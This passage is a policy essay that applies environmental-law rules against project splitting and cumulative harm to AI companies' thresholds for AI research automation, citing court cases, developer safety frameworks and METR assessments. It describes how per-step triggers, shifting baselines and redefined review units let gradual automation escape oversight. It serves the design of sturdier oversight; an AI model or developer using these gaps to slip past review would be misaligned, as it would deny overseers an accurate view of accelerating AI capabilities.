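# Cumulative-effect and anti-segmentation rules as models for AI research automation thresholds

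## Harm from many small steps, and the thresholds for AI research automation

Cumulative-effect rules require an authority to judge an action together with the other actions that add to the same harm. The closely related anti-segmentation rules stop a developer from dividing one project into parts so that the authority sees only one small part at a time. Lawyers call this practice segmentation, project splitting or salami-slicing. Both kinds of rules exist in environmental law, medical device regulation, nuclear and aviation safety, radiation protection, air pollution control and banking.

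AI companies now face a similar problem. AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and engineering work that people used to do. It grows gradually as models improve, engineers give them better tools and companies run more of them at once. Several companies have set thresholds for it. A threshold is a stated level or change that triggers a duty, such as a review, a report, a safeguard or a halt.

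These thresholds respond to a worry about the speed of AI progress. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, argues that AI which greatly accelerates AI research could bring dangerous capabilities within reach before anyone has learned to manage them. It could also let a few people gain power faster than regulators can respond, and push rival companies to rush. The argument applies whether the acceleration comes from one model or from a long series of modest improvements.

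### How small steps reach a large total

Suppose a company must call in reviewers whenever a new model speeds up its research by more than 20% compared with the previous model. The company then builds five models in a row, each of which speeds up research by 15%. Because each gain is below 20%, the company never has to call in reviewers. But the gains multiply, so after the fifth model, research runs at 1.15^5, or about 2.01, times its starting pace.

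The trigger failed because the reviewers used a rolling reference. They compared each model with the one before it, so they measured a 15% increase every time. Had they used a fixed reference and compared every model with the pace before the first one, the second model would have exceeded the 20% trigger.

Smaller steps still produce a doubling, but more of them are needed. With steps of size s, a doubling takes ln 2 / ln(1 + s) steps, rounded up, which is eight steps at 10% and fifteen at 5%.

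A running total helps only if reviewers combine the steps correctly. Adding five speed-ups of 15% gives 75%, which implies a pace 1.75 times the original, but the true pace is 2.01 times the original. The sum passes 100% only at the seventh model, when the true pace is 2.66 times the original. Speed-ups of this kind are not additive, so reviewers have to multiply the speed-up factors or add their logarithms.

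The economist Alfred Kahn gave the general idea its usual name in his 1966 article *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers chose the car, the bus or the plane one trip at a time, each for sensible reasons, without ever having to decide whether the town should keep its railway. The railway lost so much business that it ended the service.

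The pattern Kahn described in markets is just as familiar in environmental law. *Introducing Cumulative Environmental Impacts as a Central Problem for Law* (Nelson, 2025) describes several cases, including the Bathurst caribou herd in northern Canada, which has declined as diamond mines, roads and exploration each changed part of its range. Nelson cites a definition she calls influential, which covers the impact of an action "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever carries those out. She advises rule-makers to start with what they want to protect, then look for every action that affects it, large or small, before deciding whom to regulate.

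Nelson concentrates on the hardest cases, in which many actors cause harm over long periods and across legal boundaries. Automation inside a single AI company is simpler because one actor takes all the steps and holds all the records. But it is harder to measure than habitat loss, which a regulator can count in hectares, because there is no agreed unit for the pace of AI research.

### What the developers' thresholds require

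Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, meeting either of two tests is enough to cross the threshold.

Anthropic meets the substitution test if its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

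The acceleration test has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. It must be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

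"Double" has a particular meaning here, and Anthropic gives a worked figure for it. Suppose that in a normal year the company uses three times as much computing power as the year before and that its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means achieving in one year what would normally take two, and two normal years give 9 × 9, or 81. A reader who took "double" to mean twice nine would set the line at 18, which corresponds to only about 1.3 normal years of progress. Anthropic adds that doubling the productivity of researchers is a different matter, because twice the input need not yield twice the progress. The gap can be wide. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, while staff with access to the best internal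 model put their own productivity at around 12 times normal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and with the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. The current rate must be double both. The second comparison guards against false alarms. If a company once had two unusually fast years without AI help, it should not treat a return to that pace as a sign of automation.

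The same comparison can miss gradual automation. When Anthropic revised the test in July, it decided that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if that progress was dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. It reasoned that the threshold should capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI in a loop, and that a steady trend may stay steady if other factors keep slowing research down. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means a company could hand over most of its research to AI, step by step, without meeting the acceleration test, as long as ideas became harder to find at a matching rate. The substitution test would apply only when the models could replace everyone. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, may be sensible.

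On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. In the amended prospectus, quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document released with the model), Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is going.

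OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds, quoted here in their 2025 wording, which either company may have changed since. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set the "High" level at the point where a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. A model could reach the "Critical" level either as an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by producing a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that speed sustained for several months. If each step speeds research up by 15%, it takes five steps to double the pace and twelve to reach a fivefold pace.

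The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. At the acceleration level, the use of AI has made AI development substantially faster than historical rates. At the automation level, a model can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

### When small steps defeat a threshold

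A company cannot evade a threshold set at an absolute level by taking small steps. Similarly, a police officer with a speed gun can tell that a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour without knowing how gradually it accelerated. The substitution test sets an absolute level. The acceleration test does too, though less obviously, because doubling a fixed reference pace gives a fixed level. If the old pace was P, the duty begins at 2P, whether the company gets there in one jump or in fifty increments. The same holds for OpenAI's comparison with 2024.

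A trigger can instead depend on the change at each step, and the five models above showed how that fails. Such triggers tend to appear in the procedural parts of a policy, where a company decides whether a new AI model needs a fresh analysis. Anthropic's duty to publish an analysis between its regular reports, for instance, depends on whether a model is "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analysed.

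A vague level can work almost like a per-step trigger. If nobody can say exactly where "substantially faster" begins, reviewers will tend to ask the easier question of whether the new model differs much from the last one they cleared, and it seldom does. Putting a number on the level reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as Anthropic's case shows. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of 15 July had already crossed the line. Zinner relates that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the risk report, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the line. All these positions are defensible when the uncertainty is larger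 than the distance to the line. METR's later estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a single 15% step would fall within it.

Anthropic has described the threshold as difficult to operationalize, and it revised the test in April and July 2026. There may be good reasons for each revision. But a threshold guards against small steps only while its definition stays the same, and a company that changes the definition every few months has to show that it did not raise the threshold as its models improved.

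A separate difficulty is that assessors often ask what a given model adds, although better tools and more agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) also increase automation. If, in a hypothetical year, a new model makes research 10% faster, better software around the model adds a further 20%, and running many more agents at once adds a further 25%, research becomes 1.65 times as fast (1.10 × 1.20 × 1.25). An assessor who looks only at the new model finds 10%, and later assessments will also miss the rest unless somebody measures the company's research as a whole.

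The total also depends on which models are counted. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it included recent internal models. Someone who looked only at public models, he writes, could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump. A rule that applies to releases would therefore leave the systems that do the research out of the total.

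Gradual change gives the regulator time, and Davidson's proposal relies on this. He regards AI as very dangerous once it makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress here means gains from better algorithms, prompts, tools and training methods, not from more computing power. His warning sign is progress at double the 2020–23 pace, or three years' worth in 18 months or less, where AI is plausibly the cause. For a company that used to halve its training compute requirements every year, this means an eightfold reduction in 18 months. He proposes that companies measure their progress every two months and pause if they see the warning sign, unless they have strong protective measures in place.

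Davidson chose a long period so that a lucky few months would not trigger the warning, but a long period also delays it. If the pace rises by 15% every three months, it passes double the old pace in the fifth quarter, but the average over the previous 18 months reaches double only early in the eighth. By then the current pace is 3.06 times the old one, already beyond the level that the warning was meant to precede. Davidson also allows a shorter version, one year's progress in six months, for cases where AI is highly likely to be the cause. At the same growth rate, the shorter version triggers the warning in the sixth quarter, when the pace is 2.31 times the old one.

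Neither version works if research accelerates suddenly, as Davidson recognises, because little time passes between double and triple speed. He therefore adds a test of each new model on a set of research tasks, easy enough that any model able to triple the pace would pass. Comparison with a fixed past period detects gradual acceleration, but a company that adopts a cumulative rule still needs to test each new model to detect sudden jumps.

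### The parts of a cumulative rule

A number such as "double" is only one part of a cumulative rule. Whoever writes the rule has to specify the unit, the reference, the quantity, the window, the consequence and the record-keeper. The table lists these six elements for Anthropic's acceleration test and Davidson's warning sign.

| Part | What it settles | Anthropic's acceleration test | Davidson's warning sign |
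|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | The thing to which the rule applies | The company's overall progress | The company's software progress |
| Reference | The point of comparison | Both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate without significant AI contributions | The pace of 2020–23 |
| Quantity | What the assessors measure | Aggregate AI capabilities | Compute needed for a given capability, plus gains from prompts, tools and fine-tuning |
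| Window | The period over which steps count together | One year's progress against two at baseline | 18 months, or six if AI is highly likely to be the cause |
| Consequence | What happens at the threshold | Planned security, monitoring and alignment work; outside review of heavily redacted risk reports | A pause, unless protective measures are in place |
| Record-keeper | Who holds the figures and does the sum | The company | The company |

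The rules differ most in what happens once a threshold is crossed. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model. It recommends stricter safety measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

The same party keeps the records in both columns, which limits what outsiders can check. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic's data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by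 saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report from the company on where it stands against its own policy.

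## What counts as one project: rules against segmentation

Someone has to decide which of a company's steps count as one project before adding them up. Environmental authorities have made this kind of decision for about fifty years, usually when a developer applies to build a road, a pipeline or a housing estate. The decision often determines whether a full review happens, because a large project needs one and a small piece of it may not.

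### Connected actions and independent utility

In the United States the main statute is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970. A federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before it takes or permits a major action that significantly affects the environment. If the agency is unsure whether the effects are significant, it first writes a much shorter environmental assessment, and the review ends there if it finds no significant impact. NEPA requires the agency to study the consequences before acting, but not to choose the cleaner option. Even so, a developer can save years by splitting a project into smaller parts, if the agency writes a short assessment of each and finds no significant impact from any of them.

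The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, wrote regulations in 1978 to prevent segmentation. Agencies had to cover "connected actions" in a single document. Two actions were connected if one triggered the other, if one could not go ahead unless the other happened earlier or at the same time, or if both were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them. Agencies also had to consider actions together if their combined effects were significant, or if they had enough in common, such as timing or location.

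The Ninth Circuit's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) is an easy case under these rules. The US Forest Service wanted to build a gravel road into a roadless part of Idaho so that it could sell the timber there. It assessed the road and each timber sale separately, and found no significant impact each time. A lower court accepted this because it thought a joint study would involve "needless speculation" about future sales. The appeal judges disagreed and ordered one impact statement for the road and the sales. The Forest Service was already approving sales when the case began, so a joint study would have required little speculation.

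Other cases depend on whether a part would be worth building alone, which American courts call independent utility. In *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, listed four conditions for reviewing part of a project separately. The part must have logical end points, have substantial independent utility, leave room to consider alternatives, and not irretrievably commit federal money to related projects. Subway planners had dropped a longer route in favour of a short one, and the court allowed them to review the short route without considering possible extensions.

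The D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014) shows how the test can defeat splitting. Between 2010 and 2013, the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company laid wide new pipe alongside an old, narrow line in four separate projects. The first covered about 130 miles and left seven gaps, which the other three filled. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate gas pipelines, reviewed each project separately and found no significant impact from the third, the Northeast Project. Environmental groups said that this project alone cleared 265 acres of forest and that the four together permanently deforested 628 acres.

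The judges rejected FERC's argument that the Northeast Project had independent utility because shippers had signed contracts for the capacity it added. Gas does not enter or leave the line between the new sections, so no customer could use the Northeast Project without the others. The projects were also linked financially, since Tennessee Gas had calculated its price from the costs of both the first and third projects, and had told FERC that the third was cheap because the first had been expensive. The judges added that if a contract were enough to prove independent utility, a company could submit its pipeline for review a hundred yards at a time.

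Timing also mattered to the D.C. Circuit judges, who said that if the first project had been in service for a decade before FERC considered the third, the gap would have supported separate review. But FERC was handling the applications at overlapping times. Tennessee Gas said it had not known at the start that it would upgrade the whole line. The judges replied that this might well be true, but FERC could still see the links by the time it reviewed the third project. So an agency can prevent segmentation without predicting the whole series, as long as it looks back at earlier projects when the next one arrives. The remedy was weak because the judges sent the matter back to FERC in June 2014, after the company had built all four projects.

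The same court had upheld separate review in 1987 in *Coalition on Sensible Transportation v. Dole*, a case about widening some sixteen miles of Interstate 270 in Maryland. Drivers join and leave that road all along its length, so widening it is useful whatever happens to neighbouring roads. The judges noted that each part of a highway network helps traffic on the other parts. If agencies had to review projects together whenever the projects benefit one another, no highway project could count as independent. This warning also applies to AI research, where nearly all projects benefit one another.

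### What changed in 2025 and 2026

CEQ's regulations are no longer in force. They rested on an executive order that President Carter issued in 1977. Behimer and Courchesne's *NEPA Without CEQ* recounts that in 2024 a panel of the D.C. Circuit concluded that such an order could not give CEQ the power to make binding rules. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025. According to the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), CEQ repealed its regulations with effect from 11 April 2025 and made the repeal final on 8 January 2026. The principle against segmentation survives in the statute, the earlier court decisions and the agencies' own rules, but agencies no longer share a common text that defines connected actions.

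The Supreme Court then narrowed what agencies have to study. On 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, it ruled 8–0 for the backers of an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had approved the line without studying in detail the extra drilling and refining it would lead to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the majority held that an agency may draw a "manageable line" around the project before it and leave out projects that are separate in time or place. The agency may do this even when it can foresee those projects and when they would not happen without the first. Three justices reached the same result on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject a railway because of the freight it would carry.

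*Seven County* affects segmentation cases, although it was not really one itself, because nobody had split a single oil project into a railway and wells. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, argue that it may blur the boundary between separate projects and unlawful segmentation. They say judges decide for themselves whether an agency has authority over another project, because that is a question of law, but must now defer to the agency on whether the projects are separate in time and place, because that is a question of fact. Under the majority opinion, an agency may still have to treat projects as one if they are closely linked in both time and location, but Mondaq's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of Environmental Review Under NEPA* notes that courts defer to the agency there too. A court that deferred in this way would find it harder to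 examine end points and pricing as closely as the judges did in the Tennessee Gas case.

The D.C. Circuit soon went further in *Sierra Club and Appalachian Voices v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)* (2025). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, planned to replace a coal unit with a gas turbine and had promised to buy all the capacity of a new 32-mile pipeline for 20 years. Although the two projects depended heavily on each other, two of the three judges held that they were not connected actions, because FERC has no authority over power plants. The third judge did not join that part of the opinion, though she agreed that any error would have been harmless. FERC had considered the combined effects of the pipeline and the plant, and the power company had written its own 1,662-page impact statement.

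Legal Planet's *NEPA Update* (2025) criticises the court for starting with a broad reading of *Seven County*, and assuming that the result carried over to the Natural Gas Act, rather than starting with the Act itself. If the Act, under which FERC licenses pipelines, obliged FERC to take the gas plant as given, then the effects of choosing gas were irrelevant to its decision and the case was simple. The objection matters because a limit on connected actions that comes from NEPA applies to all agencies, not just those covered by one energy statute.

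Two months earlier, the same court had upheld FERC's approval of a 1,000-foot pipeline across the Mexican border. Mallen, Das and colleagues report in *DC Circuit Embraces Seven County in FERC Pipeline Review Proceeding* (2025) that environmental groups had wanted FERC to consider it together with a 155-mile line inside Texas. The border section is about 0.12 per cent of the combined length.

Agencies' new procedures vary. The Department of the Interior has moved most of its procedures out of binding regulation and into a handbook, so that it can change them more quickly. The handbook keeps the idea of connected actions and largely follows the 1978 wording, according to JD Supra's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures*, but the department considers only the federal action itself, not independent activities by others. Its regulations also now let bureaus apply several categorical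 exclusions to one proposal made up of many smaller actions. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect and so needs no assessment. Officials must still check for extraordinary circumstances, but otherwise they can exempt the whole proposal because each part is exempt, which is close to what the rule against segmentation was supposed to stop. The environmental law group Earthjustice called the department's approach to segmentation and connected actions inappropriate, and made the same complaint about the Department of Agriculture's procedures.

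It is too early to measure how these changes affect splitting. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, found that agencies won 92% of the 13 NEPA rulings it counted after *Seven County*, but that count covers disputes of every kind. Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) notes that agencies need time to complete reviews under the new procedures, and that opponents can challenge those reviews in court only once they are complete.

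### The European approach

The European Union's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive requires an assessment for projects likely to have significant effects. For many types of project, member states set size thresholds, which gives developers a reason to stay just below them. The leading case on splitting projects is C-142/07, *Ecologistas en Acción* (2008). Madrid had handled the rebuilding of its M-30 ring road as a set of separate projects. The Court of Justice held that a developer may not defeat the directive's purpose by splitting a project. Authorities must also consider the combined effect of several projects if they would have significant effects together but would otherwise all escape assessment.

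This rule is based on the outcome, so an authority does not have to prove that the developer meant to avoid a review, or that each part would be useless alone. The unit it assesses can also extend beyond its jurisdiction. In case C-205/08, *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten*, a power line ran for about 7 kilometres in Austria and about 41 in Italy. The Austrian authority had counted only its own stretch, which was below the 15-kilometre threshold. The Court told it to consider the length of the entire line. American judges would probably have decided the question the other way after the Tennessee Valley Authority case.

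*Regione Puglia*, case C-110/20, shows the limit of the European rule. Italian law capped an offshore oil exploration permit at 750 square kilometres. A company applied for four permits for adjoining areas in the Adriatic, each just under the cap, and the region of Puglia argued that this evaded the cap. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law allows a state to grant one company adjoining permits whose total area exceeds the cap for a single permit, provided that the authorities assess their combined effects.

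English courts make the same distinction between one project and several projects with combined effects. In *Larkfleet Homes v. South Kesteven* (2015), a council had approved a link road near Grantham that would also serve a planned housing estate. A rival housebuilder argued that the road and the estate were one project. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the road had its own purpose, to take traffic out of the town. It accepted that the two would have cumulative effects, but held that this did not make them one project. The council could assess those effects as far as possible when it considered the road, and again when the housing application arrived. The court reasoned that the planning system would become very slow if every related scheme had to wait for studies of all the others.

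A council can misuse that freedom, as *Ashchurch Rural Parish Council v. Tewkesbury* (2023) shows. Tewkesbury had approved a road bridge over a railway that would be useless without a large housing development. Its planners assessed the bridge alone because nobody had yet applied to build the houses. They still counted the benefits of the future housing in the bridge's favour, but left out the harm it might do. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission. The council decides what counts as one project, but it has to exercise its own judgement and cannot simply adopt the scope of the application.

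In *Wingfield v. Canterbury* (2019), the High Court listed some factors for deciding whether schemes count as one project, no single one of which is decisive: whether the sites have the same owner, whether the authority decides the applications at the same time, whether the schemes depend on each other to function, and whether each could stand alone.

### Three possible units for AI research

An AI developer could define a project as one model release, a line of models that build on each other, or its whole research operation, including tools, agents and models it never releases. The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose the earlier example's gains of 20% from better tools and 25% from extra agents come in a year with three new models, each making research 12% faster than the one before.

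| Unit | Speed-up that reviewers find | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| One model release | 12%, on three occasions | Earlier releases, tools and extra agents |
| A line of models | 40% (1.12³) | Tools, extra agents and models outside the line |
| The whole research operation | 111% (1.12³ × 1.20 × 1.25) | Effects on research at other companies |

The independent utility test would not lead reviewers to treat the whole research operation as one project. A company could make a strong case for having its latest model update reviewed alone. Customers pay for the update, and the company's own researchers would keep working faster with it even if the company never trained another model. The training run also has a clear end. In these respects the update is more like Interstate 270 than the Tennessee Gas pipeline, because people use each model directly. A new coding tool or a thousand extra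 agents would pass the test just as easily. Nearly every improvement is useful alone, so the test would rarely group two of them into one project.

A test based on dependence, by contrast, would join too many projects. Developers use existing models to write code and generate training data for new ones, so a reviewer might say that a new model could not have gone ahead without the previous one. But the same reasoning would join the previous model to the one before it, and so on back to the company's first system. In the Tennessee Gas pipeline case, the judges could stop at four projects because together they formed a continuous new line. AI research has no finished object of that kind. Short gaps between releases are a reason to join them, but in Tennessee Gas the timing only reinforced what the judges had already concluded from how the pipeline worked.

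A line of models seems like a reasonable compromise, but it is hard to define which models belong to the same line. A company may train a new model from scratch with methods and data it developed for the old one. It may build a specialised model for internal research and never sell it. Its engineers may also use another company's coding agents, which are outside its own line however much research they do. A company could also start a new line for ordinary technical reasons, which would restart the count.

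The most promising approach is to treat a company's whole research operation as one project. The operation would include every AI system that does AI research or engineering for the company, whoever built it, along with the surrounding tools and the number of agents at work. A rule could set this definition in advance, so reviewers would not have to argue about whether each update has independent utility. The *Wingfield* factors also support this approach, because the operation has one owner and its parts work together. In *Seven County*, by contrast, the railway, wells and refineries belonged to different businesses.

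A company-wide average can hide heavy automation in one team. If AI takes over all the work of a team that makes up 5% of the research staff, the company-wide automated share rises by only five percentage points, although that team may be the one that matters most. Google DeepMind's automation level avoids this problem because it applies to any team that works on improving AI. A company that measures its whole operation should therefore also report results for important teams.

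The review also has no natural trigger. Environmental authorities act when somebody applies for permission, but nobody applies for permission to run a research department. Reviewers would need fixed dates, and they could also review at major releases. To combine the two, a company could follow *Larkfleet* and assess a release without waiting for everything that comes after it, provided that somebody also tracks the combined effect (the subject of the next section). By the reasoning in *Ashchurch*, managers who justify an expensive internal tool by the research it will speed up should count the same speed-up when they assess the risk.

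The American experience since 2025 suggests two further precautions. The first is that legislators who want research automation reviewed as a whole need to give the regulator power over internal use from the start. A regulator whose powers begin when a company puts a model on the market may be in FERC's position, able to review the pipeline but not the power plant.

The other precaution is to have an outside reviewer approve the definition of the unit and any later change to it. *Seven County* lets an agency decide where a project ends, and the agency is at least separate from the company that wants to build, whereas AI developers decide for themselves under the voluntary policies. A developer could unintentionally end up with something like Interior's combined exclusions by classing each model update as minor, each tool as routine and each increase in agents as operational.

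### AI laws that already join steps

Two sets of AI rules already prevent a developer from treating each stage of training as a new start. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run on a broad mass of data. Any later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether before or after the model goes on sale.

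A provider might use 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^24 for each of two further rounds of training. None of these steps exceeds the threshold alone. But amounts of compute, unlike research speed-ups, can be added together, and the total here is 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds it.

The Commission treats changes by other companies differently. As a guide, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

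California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a similar provision. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers must count both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification they apply to an earlier model. The act's strictest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, is above 500 million dollars, so a developer would not avoid them by moving the research into a subsidiary.

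Both definitions cover more than a single release, but neither covers a whole line of models. Under the EU guidelines, a new pre-training run begins a new lifecycle, even if the old model wrote most of the code for it. SB 53 counts the compute used to train a model and later modify it, so the count also restarts for a successor trained from scratch. SB 53 separately requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries give California some information about the research operation, but the act sets no threshold for how much of the research AI may do.

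Training compute is also the wrong quantity for that purpose. A company can use ten times as much of it to train a video model without automating any of its research. It can also keep the same model, give it better tools and use ten times as many copies to work on its next system. Those copies add nothing to either total unless their output becomes training data.

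## Adding each new step to those before it: cumulative impact assessment

After an authority decides what counts as one project, it must still work out how much harm the project adds to everything that came before, usually through cumulative impact assessment. An assessor chooses something worth protecting, such as a caribou herd or a river, adds up the pressures on it and judges whether it can withstand another.

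The definition of cumulative impact that Nelson calls influential comes from the US regulations of 1978. It counted other actions "regardless of what agency (Federal or non-Federal) or person" took them. CEQ rescinded the definition with the rest of its regulations in 2025, and Paterson (2026) argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that *Seven County* then removed the principle behind it. Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, searched the laws of 195 countries and found provisions on cumulative effects in 113 national laws on environmental assessment.

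### How an assessor does the sum

Suppose a company wants to open a mine in the range of a herd of boreal caribou. The assessor first names what she wants to protect, which here is the herd. She then sets the area and period to study. The area should be the whole range, because disturbance anywhere in it can affect the herd, and the period should run from before the main damage to the end of the mine's life. She uses old maps, surveys and the memories of local people to work out what the range used to be like.

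Next she lists everything else that disturbs the range, including existing roads and wells and other companies' planned projects. She estimates the combined effect of these and the mine, and compares it with a limit. Canada's environment ministry published a limit for boreal caribou in 2012, which the Supreme Court of British Columbia cited in *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021). The limit is that at least 65% of a herd's range should be undisturbed, which gives the herd a 60% chance of sustaining itself.

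If people have already disturbed 30% of this range, and the mine would disturb another 2% and planned logging another 4%, the total would be 36%. That is just over the 35% limit, although the mine accounts for very little of it. The authority would still have to decide who must reduce the disturbance. It could refuse the mine, cut back the logging or make somebody restore old well sites first.

These figures can be added together because they measure separate pieces of land. The herd's response may be harder to predict, since one development can amplify the effects of another. Nelson (2025), in *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law*, a chapter of her book *Regulating a Thousand Cuts*, suggests that assessors present a range of possible futures instead of one precise prediction. She also stresses that the limit is partly a value judgement. If biologists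 estimate that a herd has a 60% chance of sustaining itself, someone still has to judge whether that chance is high enough.

### The choice of starting condition

The existing 30% is by far the largest figure in the caribou sum, but an assessor who uses today's range as the baseline leaves it out and finds a change of only 6% from the mine and the logging together. The next assessor can do the same, with the mine now included in the baseline. Comparing each AI model only with the previous one is the same mistake.

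People often make this mistake without noticing. Nelson describes a "shifting baseline syndrome", in which people forget what a place used to be like and younger generations never knew. Researchers have found it among fishers in Indonesia, Mexico and Tanzania, and in studies of wildlife in Bolivia. Records from before the damage would correct it, if someone kept them.

No baseline date is neutral. Almost any developed landscape looks badly damaged when compared with conditions before colonisation, while most projects look harmless when compared with conditions just before they began. Nelson and Shirley see an advantage in making assessors state which baseline they chose, because other people can then dispute it. *Conceptualization*, another chapter of *Regulating a Thousand Cuts*, recommends settling in advance what to protect and how much change to accept. If officials decide this separately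 for each development, their standards can loosen as the thing they are supposed to protect deteriorates. The chapter also recommends an open procedure for revising these decisions, since values and scientific knowledge change.

Some baselines shift without anyone revising them. Nelson (2025), in *Regulatory Intervention*, warns about "no net loss" targets that planners measure against an expected decline. If planners expect a forest to shrink by 2% a year, developers can meet such a target while a third of the forest disappears over twenty years.

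### Why assessments often change little

Cumulative impact assessment has a disappointing track record. Nelson cites research suggesting that environmental assessments in general do not necessarily have much effect on decisions, and Nelson and Shirley expect little from the laws they counted unless governments implement them better. Poor information is part of the problem. Agencies of the same government often record data in incompatible ways, and companies may withhold theirs for commercial reasons. In Australia's Bowen Basin, a group that began cooperating on mine water discharges found 100 duplicated monitoring points.

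Nelson argues that providing good information is only one of four functions the law must perform. It must also define what to protect and how much harm is acceptable (which she calls conceptualization), give somebody the power to intervene, and coordinate the authorities and other people involved. If one function is missing, the others may achieve nothing. For example, officials can know exactly how polluted a river is but have no power to stop the pollution.

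British Columbia had this problem for years, as the Supreme Court of British Columbia recounts. In 2011 the province's Forest Practices Board reported that only major projects such as mines and pipelines needed a cumulative assessment, not the many minor activities that officials approved all the time. An assessor who did find a problem would have "no one to tell", because different officials approved logging and wells, and none was responsible for the combined effect.

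In 2016 the province approved a policy on cumulative effects that covered forest biodiversity, aquatic ecosystems, grizzly bears and moose. Officials had earlier promised assessments of all four by autumn 2015, but by the summer of 2020 they had completed only the one on grizzly bears. When the deputy chief forester had to set a logging limit, he had no guidance on how to use that assessment. The policy created no new legal duties. The official who had managed its development testified at trial that it had not set any thresholds for acceptable change by May 2014 and "never does."

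Small activities can also escape because nobody includes them in the rules. EU law automatically requires an assessment for a poultry farm with more than 60,000 hens. Ten farms with 59,000 hens each, or 590,000 in total, would avoid the automatic requirement, although authorities can still ask for assessments because of the farms' combined effect. In other cases, lawmakers deliberately exempt small activities to save money or avoid burdening people.

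Nelson describes several alternatives to a complete exemption. In Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, boat owners need a permit for a mooring, which can damage seagrass, and the authority may ask them to pay into a fund for repairs. The Seychelles began its plan to restore shark populations by identifying and recording small-scale fishers, so that it could regulate them later. Similarly, an AI company could record each minor model update and its estimated effect on the speed of research without fully reviewing it, then include all of these updates in the next full review.

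### *Yahey v. British Columbia*

Treaty 8 dates from 1899, and the ancestors of the Blueberry River First Nations joined it in 1900. The treaty protects their right to hunt, trap and fish in what is now northeastern British Columbia, but allows the government to "take up" land for purposes such as settlement, mining and logging. The Crown's negotiators also promised that people would be as free to hunt and fish as if they had never signed.

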